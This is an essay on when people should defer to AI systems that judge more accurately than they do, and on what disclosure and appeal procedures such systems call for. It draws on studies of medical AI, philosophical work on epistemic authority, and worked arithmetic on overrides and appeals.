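# Transparency and challenge procedures for AI outputs that exceed human judgement

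## When a system judges better than the people who use it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, score credit applications, flag benefit claims for investigation and answer questions on almost any subject. In some of these tasks, they make fewer mistakes than the people who act on their answers. If a doctor overrules a more accurate system, the result will usually be worse, but a doctor who never overrules it passes on every error it makes. Much of the argument over transparency and challenge procedures for AI is about how to deal with this problem. The questions include whether companies and public bodies should have to disclose how such a system performs and how it reaches its answers, whether the people it affects should be able to dispute an answer and have it changed, and whether someone who judges less accurately than the system can check its work well enough to catch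 the errors.

The discovery that models can out-predict experts is older than modern AI. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) dates it at least to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work, which compared experts' informal predictions with those of simple formulas that used a few numbers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared newer systems with people at research itself, by having 20 AI models and 24 human researchers design machine-learning experiments under the same computing budget. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed on average less than half the computing time of the best human attempts to get comparable results.

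### Better than whom, and on which cases

An AI output exceeds human judgement when the system that produced it is right more often, on a stated class of cases, than the people who would otherwise judge or review those cases. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a similarly relative definition of an epistemic authority, a source so much better placed to answer some question that its answer is a reason for belief. A source is an authority for a particular person, in a particular domain, at a particular time, whereas expertise means meeting a fixed standard. For example, a program that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray may be an authority for a family doctor but not for a paediatric radiologist, and for neither of them if the hand belongs to an adult.

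A system that is right more often than its reviewer (the person whose job is to check its output) can still be wrong in a particular case. Suppose the system gets 95 yes-or-no cases in 100 right, the reviewer gets 85 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 18 or 19 cases in 100, and the reviewer will be right in about 4 of those. Always deferring to the system is her best policy if she has no way to tell which 4, but it wastes any ability she has to identify them.

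Lange lists four circumstances in which a user should hold back from relying on a system with the better record: the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, there are signs of bias or recurring error, an equally reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. A system can also have the relevant fact among its inputs and give it no weight. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, put a published case to OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions from clinical guidelines and similar documents. The patient, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet, was taking diltiazem, which can cause such swelling, and furosemide to relieve it. OpenEvidence proposed more furosemide. Her own physician had stopped the diltiazem and cut the furosemide, and both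 the swelling and the heart condition improved. This is a single case chosen by critics of the technology, so it doesn't show how often the service errs, but it does illustrate the kind of error that a system with a good average record can still make.

A claim that a system judges better than people should also say which people. *A generalized deep learning model for heart failure diagnosis* compares a system that reads heart ultrasound with four senior physicians. With a single image per case, the system was right 85 per cent of the time and the physicians 82, 76, 55 and 32 per cent. Over the whole test, the system did significantly better than the median physician but not significantly better than the best one, who did slightly better than the system when each case had two images. A headline could accurately report either result. With only four physicians, the lack of a significant difference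 between the system and the best physician doesn't show that they are equally good.

Studies vary widely in whom they compare the AI with. Among the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review, five compared it with specialist physicians, three with non-specialists or nurses and two with expert panels, while eight used only a reference standard. In one of the 20, by Cao and colleagues, the system caught 70 of 76 positive cases and raised 198 false alarms, while local radiologists caught 25 cases and raised 25 false alarms. Whether the system's judgement was better depends on how harmful missed cases and false alarms are, which accuracy figures don't measure. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) also raises the question of whether a system with a generalist's range and a specialist's depth should be compared with one physician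 or a whole hospital team. Jaffe and Sherburn set a fairly high standard by using the best human attempt at each task, though with 24 experts over eight tasks that means the best of about three.

### How anyone can tell

To show that a system is right more often than people, someone has to know what the right answers were. The best source is what happens afterwards: the borrower repays or does not, the patient recovers or dies. Next best is an answer that someone can certify without relying on the judgement under test. A biopsy does this for a mammogram. Xu and colleagues did it by construction. They generated pictures of scattered coloured shapes and asked people and a model which colour or shape was the most common, so that the computer's own count supplied the truth. (Their human annotators averaged 84 per cent on colours and only 54 per cent on shapes.)

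Where neither is available, developers commonly ask a panel of experts and score the system by how often it agrees with them. This score cannot show that the system judges better than the panel, because it treats the panel's label as the truth and counts every disagreement as the system's error, even when the system was right and the panel wrong.

Kaul and Khurshid work out how little such agreement can establish. HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, uses the language model GPT-4.1 to grade answers, and its makers concluded that the model agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. Kaul and Khurshid took the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three agreed on 3,380 of them, or 66.2 per cent. Nobody knows the truth about the rest. If GPT-4.1 was right every time, it scores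 100 per cent and the clinicians 78.5. If it was wrong wherever anyone disagreed, it scores 66.2 per cent and the clinicians about 88. The labels are consistent with both extremes. The real figures presumably fall somewhere between, but the labels give no way of finding where.

Disagreement among experts also limits how well a system can score, whatever its ability, because it cannot agree with all of them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagree on about 22.5 per cent of cases, and attributes much of GPT-4.1's middling score as a grader to that disagreement. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) reports that experts often differ from each other more than AI models differ from the experts' consensus. Some study designs are also circular. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a study of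 software for pets' X-rays, objects that the study counted the AI's own reading towards the majority opinion that defined the right answer.

A system can still surpass the experts whose labels it learned from, though those labels limit what anyone can prove. Xu and colleagues cite 1970 work by Goldberg, who found that a model trained only to imitate experts' predictions could do better than the experts on new cases, plausibly because a formula applies the expert's rule more consistently than the expert does.

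Xu and colleagues also found a way to get some proof out of imperfect labels. Suppose that *K* annotators are right with average probability *p*, and that one annotator's being right never makes another's being right less likely. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so the rate at which annotators agree cannot be lower than *p* squared. Turned round, this gives a ceiling on how good the average annotator can be:

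$$p \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(\ell_i=\ell_j)}$$

Here ℓᵢ is the label that annotator *i* gives, and the sum counts each annotator as agreeing with themselves. The model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label, as long as the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake when the combined label is wrong. If this lower bound is above the upper bound on the annotators' accuracy, the model is more accurate than the annotators. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 10,000 items and five annotators for each, the annotators' upper bound was 0.904 and a model called SemBERT scored 0.919.

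This shows that the model beats the average annotator, but the method doesn't compare it with the best one. The condition about mistakes is also least likely to hold where it matters most, because a model trained on people's labels may have learned their mistakes. Xu and colleagues could confirm the condition only on the coloured shapes, and they advise collecting a small set of certified answers wherever possible.

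*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) examines whether AI tools that score well against experts' labels also work well in practice. The researchers spent eleven months in the radiology department of a large American hospital while its managers tried out five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy against labels from qualified experts, but all five disappointed when the hospital ran them on its own cases. One tool, meant to outline brain tumours, included half the scalp in its outline.

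The hospital judged its pilots mostly by its own radiologists' labels, with pathology findings or a three-month follow-up for some of the breast images. It had little else to use for bone age and tumour outlines, because no absolute measure exists and further tests add almost nothing. The pilots therefore mostly showed that tools that matched one set of experts failed to match another. This is a good reason to doubt the published scores, but it is weak evidence about whether the tools or the radiologists judge better.

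### Three classes of output

How much people can know about a system's superiority depends on the kind of question it answers. Some outputs can be checked later against what happened. When a lender's system predicts whether an applicant will default, the lender finds out within a few years if it makes the loan. With enough loans, it can compare the system's record with that of its loan officers. But nobody learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Similarly, Kaul and Khurshid point out that clinicians never see how a patient would have done on the other treatment. Even when the outcome does become known, it is too late to help the person whose case it was.

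Other outputs are checkable, meaning that testing them takes less skill or effort than producing them did, so it hardly matters how much cleverer the system is than its user. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of a conference timetable that an AI has drawn up and claims has no clashes. Drawing it up is laborious, but if Lee is giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15, a user can reject the claim by looking at those two entries. Accepting the claim takes more work, because if the timetable breaks only one of, say, 200 requirements, checking one requirement at random will miss the clash 199 times in 200. A formal proof is the purest case, since a program called a proof assistant can check every step, though someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one they meant.

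The remaining outputs are not easy to test, and later events do not show whether they were right. For example, an AI might advise a laboratory to spend three years on one line of research and drop another. The laboratory will see how the chosen line turns out, but success may be luck, and there will be no result from the abandoned line to compare it with.

*TasteVal* comes close to testing this kind of judgement, but covers only part of it. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. They measured design and interpretation using problems with a fast, clean numerical score, but did not measure the choice of problems. When they hid the scoring rule in four of the eight tasks, the model Opus 5.0's performance relative to the experts fell by about half. With so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant,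 and the experts in the comparison had been given the rule. The transcripts also showed a weakness that can't be seen in the total scores. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured how far results vary by chance before trusting an improvement, while the model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this. These limits make it hard to establish that a system exceeds human judgement on the wisdom of a plan, and such a claim would be hard to use even if it were true.

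An output can move from one class to another. A mammogram reading moves into the same class as the loans if the patient has a biopsy, but stays in the same class as the research plan if she never comes back.

### What to disclose, and who may object

Disclosure can mean at least five things, and people who argue about transparency often have different ones in mind. A bank may disclose only that an AI system had a part in a loan decision. It may disclose how often the system is right, on which cases and compared with whom. It may state a confidence level for the individual output, such as an 80 per cent chance of default. It may give reasons, for instance that the applicant's debts are high for her income. Or it may disclose the code, the training data and the model's numerical weights.

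Performance figures describe a class of cases, so they bear on whether to trust the system in general, while confidence levels and reasons concern the individual case. In *Contestable AI by Design*, a review of research on systems that people can dispute, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) note that confidence levels let an operator pick out the decisions that need a closer look. They also distinguish an explanation of how a system reached its answer from a justification of why the answer is a good one, and they want anyone who means to object to have both. Where a company has a fair claim to secrecy, they suggest that it show the system's internals to a trusted intermediary. The stated reasons for an answer differ most from the internal process in language models. Zhang and colleagues stress that such a model can write a persuasive explanation that does not describe how it reached its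 answer, and they propose checking the content of the explanation without examining the internals.

A decision is contestable if someone can dispute it on stated grounds and have it changed. Three parties may want to challenge an output. The operator, the person or body that uses the output to decide or act, can often override it before it takes effect. The decision subject, the person whom the decision concerns, usually learns of it afterwards and has to ask for a review. An outside body, such as a regulator or a campaigning organisation, can examine the whole system and the pattern of its decisions. Alfrink and colleagues warn that individual appeals shift the work onto the people with the least time and information for it. Appeals also deal with decisions one at a time, so harm to a whole group can go unnoticed.

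### Trusting too much and too little

People who check a machine's output can show automation bias, the tendency to accept an output, or the absence of an alert, without giving due weight to contrary evidence. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a radiologist passes over a lump she would have noticed on her own because the software marked nothing on the mammogram. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output despite contrary evidence. For example, the software circles a harmless shadow and the radiologist orders a biopsy, although ten years of earlier scans show the same shadow unchanged. Experiments have produced both kinds of error in trained professionals.

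A reviewer who defers to a system with a better record, and has no evidence against it in the case at hand, is acting sensibly even when the output turns out to be wrong, so following a machine is not in itself automation bias. The opposite fault to automation bias is unwarranted distrust, or algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's judgement in favour of their own worse one. Lange contrasts blind deference with this irrational scepticism.

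*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an overseer can either rely too much on the AI or end up doing all the work herself. In the study, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Faas and colleagues consider oversight effective when the overseer can detect bad outputs and step in to prevent harm. The wider goal is appropriate reliance, which means following outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. A reviewer who knows less than the system often cannot tell whether an answer is right by looking at it.

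There are four competing positions on what to do when a system judges better than its users. One is that people should generally rely on the system, because mixing in their own weaker judgement leads to more errors. Another is that operators have a duty to explain their decisions to the people affected and give them a way to challenge those decisions, however accurate the system has been. Some critics doubt that a human reviewer adds much protection, and would instead scrutinise the system itself before and during its use. Others would require the system, wherever the question allows, to give its answers in a form that a weaker judge can check.

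## The case for relying on the more accurate system

If a hospital knows that its software reads X-rays more accurately than the radiologists who check it, the simplest policy is to follow the software every time. Philosophers first made the argument for this policy about human experts. They asked what someone should do with her own opinion when she knows that another person is right more often, and some answered that she should set it aside.

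### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the argument in the 1980s with an example about shares, which Keren works through in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. An investor has to decide whether to sell, and all she knows about her adviser is that he makes the right decision more often than she does. She could follow him every time, or she could make up her own mind first and then give his view some extra weight, so that he changes her mind only in some cases. But whenever she still goes against him, she is relying on the worse judge, so she makes more mistakes overall than he does, whereas following him every time would give her his error rate.

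Applied to an AI system, the argument has four premises:

1. On a certain class of questions, the system is right more often than its user.
2. A user who adopts the system's answer every time will be right as often as the system is.
3. A user who sometimes goes against the system will be right less often than it is, because she cannot tell which of its answers are wrong.
4. On questions of this kind, she should do whatever makes her right most often.

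It follows that the system's answer should replace her own judgement, and not merely count as one more consideration.

The first premise can be tested, and the second is arithmetic. Most objections are to the third, since users do sometimes spot errors. The usual defence is that anyone who can reliably spot the system's errors in some group of cases is the better judge of those cases, so the system was never an authority on them. This saves the premise, but the argument then depends on how finely someone sorts the cases. For example, a program might be more accurate than a doctor on chest X-rays in general but less accurate on those of patients with metal implants.

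The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's argument from decisions to beliefs in 2012. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, splits her view, known as pre-emptionism, into two demands: someone who learns what an authority believes should believe it too, and should base that belief only on the fact that the authority holds it. The person need not forget their own reasons, but those reasons no longer count as grounds for the belief. They can still stop trusting the authority, as in Zagzebski's example of a doctor, sensible until now, who one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day.

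Lange states the same view about AI in order to reject it, but he also explains its appeal. Some narrow systems answer more consistently than people, can improve much faster than a human expert, and do not get tired. He adds that they work free of social and economic pressure, which is less convincing, because the companies that sell them are subject to both.

### When overriding pays

In the earlier example of a 95 per cent accurate system and an 85 per cent accurate reviewer with independent errors, the two disagree in about 185 of every 1,000 cases. The reviewer is right in about 43 of these, or 23 per cent. If she overrides the system in every disagreement, accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. If she overrides it in a randomly chosen half of them, accuracy falls to 90 per cent.

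The result does not depend much on the assumption that the two readers' errors are independent. Two readers of the same image tend to miss the same things, so they disagree less often, but the reviewer is also right in a smaller share of the disagreements. She does best if the two are never wrong together. They then disagree 200 times and she is right in 50, so with these accuracies she can be right in at most one in four disagreements.

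The size of the accuracy gap matters more. Jäger remarks that we would not normally treat someone who is right 80 per cent of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the weaker judge is right in 47 per cent of their disagreements, and relying on the weaker judge instead of the stronger one lowers accuracy by only two percentage points.

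All these figures are averages, and a reviewer is surer of some cases than of others. Suppose that yes and no were equally likely to begin with, that the system is equally accurate on both, and that it says yes. Let *q* be the probability of no on the reviewer's own evidence, leaving the system's answer aside. If her evidence is independent of the system's, the combined odds are:

$$\frac{P(\text{no})}{P(\text{yes})}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}$$

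Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions with 95 per cent accuracy, and a reviewer with independent evidence disagrees with one of its answers. She is more likely to be right than the system only if her own evidence makes her more than 95 per cent sure. If it makes her 85 per cent sure, the chance that she is right falls to 23 per cent once the system's answer is taken into account, so she should go with the system. If it makes her 99 per cent sure, the chance is 84 per cent and she should override it.

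The threshold for relying on the system changes when the possible answers are not equally likely. Suppose that one woman in 100 has breast cancer, and that a program catches 95 per cent of the cancers and clears 95 per cent of the healthy women. Among 1,000 women it raises about 59 alarms, of which nine or ten are right. A radiologist who doubts one of these alarms is probably right, even before she looks at the image. She therefore needs to know how often the program's alarms are right, which she cannot work out from its overall accuracy alone.

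The psychologist Paul Meehl described the kind of case in which a person should clearly override a formula. The formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema this week, as he usually does. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because her evidence is close to conclusive and the formula does not already account for it. Meehl also worried that experts would see such exceptions where there were none. The philosopher Alex John London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. If a doctor is right only 80 per cent of the time when she feels 99 per cent sure, most of her overrides will be mistakes.

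An operator can find out whether overrides improve accuracy by recording their outcomes. Suppose a system decides 950 of 1,000 cases correctly and a reviewer overrides it in 20. If she is right in 15 of those, the number of correct decisions rises to 960. If she is right in five, it falls to 940. The same calculation applies to appeals, but people choose which decisions to appeal and may know facts that the system did not have, so appeals may not resemble random overrides.

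### Accuracy before explanation

London has argued that medicine should put proven accuracy first, and that the history of medicine supports this. Many doctors and ethicists object to relying on a system that cannot explain its outputs, however good its record, because a human consultant can say which findings mattered and why.

London starts from the premise that an explanation is only as good as the knowledge of causes behind it. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand loads and materials well. Medicine often lacks that kind of knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not know for certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease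 from coming back, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. London adds that doctors' own judgements are often opaque too. A doctor can usually give reasons afterwards, but these may not be what led her to the decision.

He concludes that when a more accurate system is available, a general preference for simpler ones leads to avoidable deaths. He also argues that regulators should limit each system to the tasks on which it has been proven accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He wants developers to test it on varied data and run trials comparing it with ordinary care, and hospitals to keep checking it afterwards. His proposal would require disclosure of detailed performance figures, but not necessarily of the reasons for an output.

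A well-known model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. They were less likely to die because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger, and critics took this as proof that people must be able to see inside such models. London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies given the care that patients now get, and that the danger lay in using those predictions to decide whom to send home. He is right about the source of the error, but people noticed the problem by looking at how the model treated asthma. A good accuracy score would not have revealed it, though testing the model on its intended use would have, if someone had thought to do so.

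Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge that a preference for interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer a system they can understand to a more accurate one they can't, and that this alone is a reason to build the interpretable system. The argument has some force even if only accuracy matters. Suppose doctors who are right 85 per cent of the time follow a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, but only in half of their cases, chosen without regard to difficulty. They would be right 90 per cent of the time. If they always followed a system that is right 92 per cent of the time, they would be right 92 per cent of the time. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that explanations that only approximate a system's reasoning can make teams of clinicians and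 AI more accurate. Both arguments concern what doctors do with a system's output, so experiments can test them.

### What people add to a better system

If the track-record argument is right, a person who works with a more accurate system will tend to make its results worse. The largest body of evidence on this is now mainly of historical interest. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. There were losses in decision tasks and gains in content-creation tasks. When the AI was the better of the two, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone, but when the people were better, the combination beat both.

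This fits the prediction well. However, the average loss disappeared in studies from 2022 and 2023, and all of the systems are far weaker than current ones. The comparison is also demanding, because a team can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than the people would have without it.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, though with an old model, GPT-3.5. In it, 192 members of the public answered hard two-choice questions on law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The model alone got 75 per cent right. People who could question it freely got 69 per cent, which was significantly worse. Others who also read the model's arguments for each answer got 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The participants were not experts, so we can infer little from the result about what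 a surgeon would add on the surgical questions.

Recchia and colleagues re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people with a language model had beaten both people alone and the model alone. On the factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model at all, and those who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with it. The researchers suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model. This strategy can beat the model alone as long as people can answer some questions that the model can't. Once the model can answer every question they can, copying it every time does at least as well.

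*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how a person can misuse good advice. The person and the AI each see some of the available clues. A person who knew exactly how the two sets of clues overlapped could never do worse by hearing the AI's recommendation, but real people tend to treat the AI as an independent source. If a doctor sees an abnormal blood test and the AI recommends treatment partly because of the same test, she counts the test twice when she takes the recommendation as confirmation.

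Suppose that the AI has all of the doctor's clues and an equal number of others. With one simple choice of the model's other settings, her expected squared error is 0.50 when she works alone, and the AI's is 0.33. If she combines its advice with her own view as though the two were independent, she counts their shared clues twice and her error is 0.375. The advice helps her, but she would do better to copy it. Now suppose that the AI lacks half of her clues. The same double counting then gives her an error of about 0.31, slightly lower than the AI's. If she already has more than half of the AI's clues, advice from a weak AI can leave her worse off than no advice.

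Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, AI alone will eventually outperform a person using it. This depends on the AI having access to enough of the evidence. In their model, an AI that has access to only a small part of it, because the rest comes from examining the patient, may stop improving before it reaches that point.

The best evidence from practice comes from a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. In the ordinary arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read the riskiest, with the software's marks shown on the image. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5 per cent of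 cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

This is a strong case for using the software and for letting it decide how much human attention a mammogram gets. But the trial had no arm in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist corrected the software's mistakes or overruled some of its correct answers. The track-record argument depends on comparing the AI alone with the AI and a radiologist together.

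### Whether to replace one's own reasons or add to them

Keren accepts that people are often right to believe on authority but thinks the track-record argument fails to show this. Raz's investor can only sell or not sell, because not deciding has the same effect as not selling. Someone forming a belief can also suspend judgement. If the reviewer in the example gives no answer in the 185 cases where she and the system disagree, she answers the other 815 and gets only seven or eight wrong. Her error rate is then under 1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if she always followed the system, but she misses about 142 correct answers that following it would have given her. Suspending judgement makes sense if a doctor can order another test, but much less sense if an official has to decide a claim today.

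Keren also objects that a source can be better than its user and still not be good enough to believe. If a student gets most answers wrong and a friend gets slightly fewer wrong, that is no reason for the student to believe the friend. Similarly, a doctor who is right 55 per cent of the time and consults a system that is right 60 per cent of the time has learned mainly that she needs more evidence.

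Critics of pre-emptionism also argue that it discards information about confidence. When the reviewer agrees with a system that is 95 per cent accurate, the chance that the system is right rises to 99 per cent, and when she disagrees it falls to 77 per cent. The system's answer is more likely to be right in both cases, but a user who ignores her own reasons has to report 95 per cent confidence each time, and loses information that could help identify cases for a third reader. The effect is larger for rare conditions. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI that each catch 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If either one flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both do, and their evidence is independent, it is 83 per cent.

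Lange therefore defends a total-evidence view, on which users add the system's output to their own reasons and give it substantial weight. He thinks AI worsens the dangers of pre-emption, in which the output replaces those reasons. Users who see a good record may assume that the system has already considered whatever they know. The system also shows none of the hesitation or muddled reasoning that reveals when a human expert is out of his depth. And an expert who always defers may lose the skill she needs when the system fails.

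In practice, Lange's rule is closer to pre-emption than this suggests, because the user follows the system unless one of his four conditions for holding back is met. Hexsel reaches a similar position in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, which partially defends pre-emption but allows disagreement in a limited range of cases. How well Lange's rule works therefore depends a good deal on whether someone who can't judge the output can tell when his conditions are met.

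A user can sometimes recognise a question outside the system's domain. If the maker of a bone-age program states that it was tested only on children, a user without radiology training can tell that it shouldn't be used on adults. Subtler mismatches, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients, are harder to notice. A general language model has no comparable list of approved questions, so its user may not know which questions it has been shown to answer reliably.

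Recurring error is hard for one person to spot, because she handles few cases and often never learns how they turned out. Even over 100 cases with known outcomes, a system that is right 95 per cent of the time will make about five mistakes and one that has slipped to 90 per cent will make about ten, a difference that chance can easily hide. A hospital that pools thousands of cases can detect such a decline much more reliably. Checking for recurring error is therefore a job for the operator or a regulator.

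Disagreement between equally reliable sources is the easiest condition to apply, because the user only has to notice that two answers differ. If two systems are each right 95 per cent of the time and make independent errors, they disagree in 9.5 per cent of cases. Each is right in half of those, so the user has good reason to stop. But two systems built from similar data may make the same mistakes, and then their agreement will reassure her more than it should.

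The condition about evidence the system may not have considered covers the broken-leg case. It is easy to apply to a formula with six inputs, because the user can read the list, but much harder to apply to a language model that has read the whole patient file. Jäger retells a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route. Bocheński asked why, but the instructor got into his plane without answering. Bocheński obeyed without knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons for the original plan.

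Someone using an AI system can at least give it the fact and ask again, as Lange suggests. If the answer changes, the fact may have been missing before, though a language model may also have deferred to the user. If the answer stays the same, the model may have taken the fact into account properly or ignored it. The system that recommended more furosemide to the woman with swollen feet already had the information about her other drug, so a user looking only for missing facts would have found nothing wrong.

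Some outputs can be checked without expertise. Jäger discusses an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, which anyone can check by looking on a clear night. Where no such test exists, a user without the skill to judge the output can apply Lange's conditions only as far as someone else has published the system's domain and error record, arranged a second opinion or listed its inputs. Lange accepts much of this. He thinks that few current systems give users the means to notice when they should stop deferring, and that narrow, well-tested medical imaging tools come closest. Most users of other systems cannot yet do what his view requires.

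### Accuracy and expertise

Another objection is that a good record does not make a system an expert. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), deny that high predictive accuracy creates a duty to rely on a system. They start from virtue epistemology, which judges a knower by her intellectual abilities and not just by how often she is right. On this account an expert must understand her subject, and they argue that AI systems lack both this understanding and the necessary abilities. They say that a person and an AI system she has properly made her own can together become an expert and an authority.

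The track-record argument can still hold despite most of these objections. People trust a thermometer over the back of a hand without thinking it understands fever. If the aim is to be right as often as possible on a tested class of cases, it doesn't matter whether the source counts as an expert. Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person and a machine together often did worse than the machine alone, so relying on the combination would also have to be justified by its results.

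Understanding matters more when conditions change. Someone who knows why a rule works can often tell when it will stop working, whereas a good track record is evidence only about cases like those tested. Understanding also matters when the user wants more than a correct answer. Jäger points out that teachers usually want students to see where their own reasons go wrong, not to replace them with the teacher's opinion. A medical student who copies a perfect system will give correct diagnoses but learn very little medicine. The strength of this objection to the fourth premise depends on whether the person wants an answer or wants to learn.

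### From single tasks to government

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how far people should rely on AI whose judgement exceeds their own. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

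Amodei rejected Axios's description of his views. Newsweek (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and that he said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

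The track-record argument supports such a distinction. Cars make millions of similar trips, and anyone can count the crashes, so a driving system can build up a record to compare with that of human drivers. A decision about how to run a country happens once, in circumstances that will not recur, and people disagree about what would count as getting it right. Without a record, the first premise has no support. The boundary is less clear in an office that handles benefit claims. If officials follow a system on every claim, each decision is a small task whose result someone may later be able to check. But accuracy scores cannot settle the political choice of how many honest claimants the office should be willing to refuse in order to stop one fraud.

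## The case for giving people reasons and a way to challenge

Suppose an office that handles benefit claims follows its AI system on 1,000 of them and gets 950 right. A woman whose claim it refused wants to know why and wants someone to look at the claim again. Many philosophers and legal scholars think the office owes her both. They find it inadequate for the office to reply that it already used its most accurate method and that a second look by a less accurate person would probably make things worse.

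One argument for giving people reasons and a way to challenge AI outputs is that appeals correct errors, but they do so only under certain conditions. Other arguments depend less on the system's accuracy. They concern respect for the person, her ability to plead her own case and the legitimacy of public power.

### When appeals reduce errors

A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still reduce the number of errors if people who received wrong decisions are much more likely to appeal than people who received correct ones. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Sixty per cent of the people who received a wrong decision appeal, as do 5 per cent of those who received a correct one. The reviewer decides 85 per cent of appeals correctly, whether or not the original decision was right. She hears about 78 appeals, corrects 25 or 26 errors and wrongly reverses about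 seven correct decisions, so errors fall from 50 to about 32.

If 10 per cent of each group appeals, she hears appeals against five wrong decisions and 95 correct ones. She then corrects about four errors and introduces about 14, so the total number of errors rises to 60.

The break-even condition is simple. Let *N* be the number of decisions, *E* the number of wrong ones and *r* the reviewer's accuracy. If people appeal a share *w* of the wrong decisions and a share *c* of the correct ones, errors fall when:

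$$r\,w\,E > (1-r)\,c\,(N-E)$$

The left side counts the errors she corrects and the right side those she introduces. Equivalently, the share of appeals that deserve to succeed must be higher than her error rate, which here is 15 per cent. That share is 39 per cent in the first example and 5 per cent in the second. With these figures, people with a wrong decision have to be about 3.4 times as likely to appeal as people with a correct one to meet this condition.

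A sceptic can reply that everyone the office refuses has a motive to appeal, whether or not the refusal was right. Suppose the office refuses 300 of the 1,000 claims, 30 of them wrongly, and the other 20 errors are payments to people who do not qualify. If all 300 appeal, only 10 per cent of them should win. The reviewer correctly reverses 25 or 26 refusals but also wrongly reverses 40 or 41. Wrongful refusals fall from 30 to four or five, but wrongful payments triple, so total errors rise from 50 to about 65. The office may still prefer this result if it thinks that refusing an eligible claimant is much worse than paying an ineligible one.

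The strength of the reply depends on what people know about their own cases. A student accused of cheating knows whether she cheated, and a claimant usually knows what she earned. If appealing takes effort, both have less reason to appeal when they know the decision was right. A loan applicant cannot know whether she would have repaid, so her decision to appeal may show little more than her confidence. The office could discourage weak appeals by making the process harder, but that would also deter people with little time or information.

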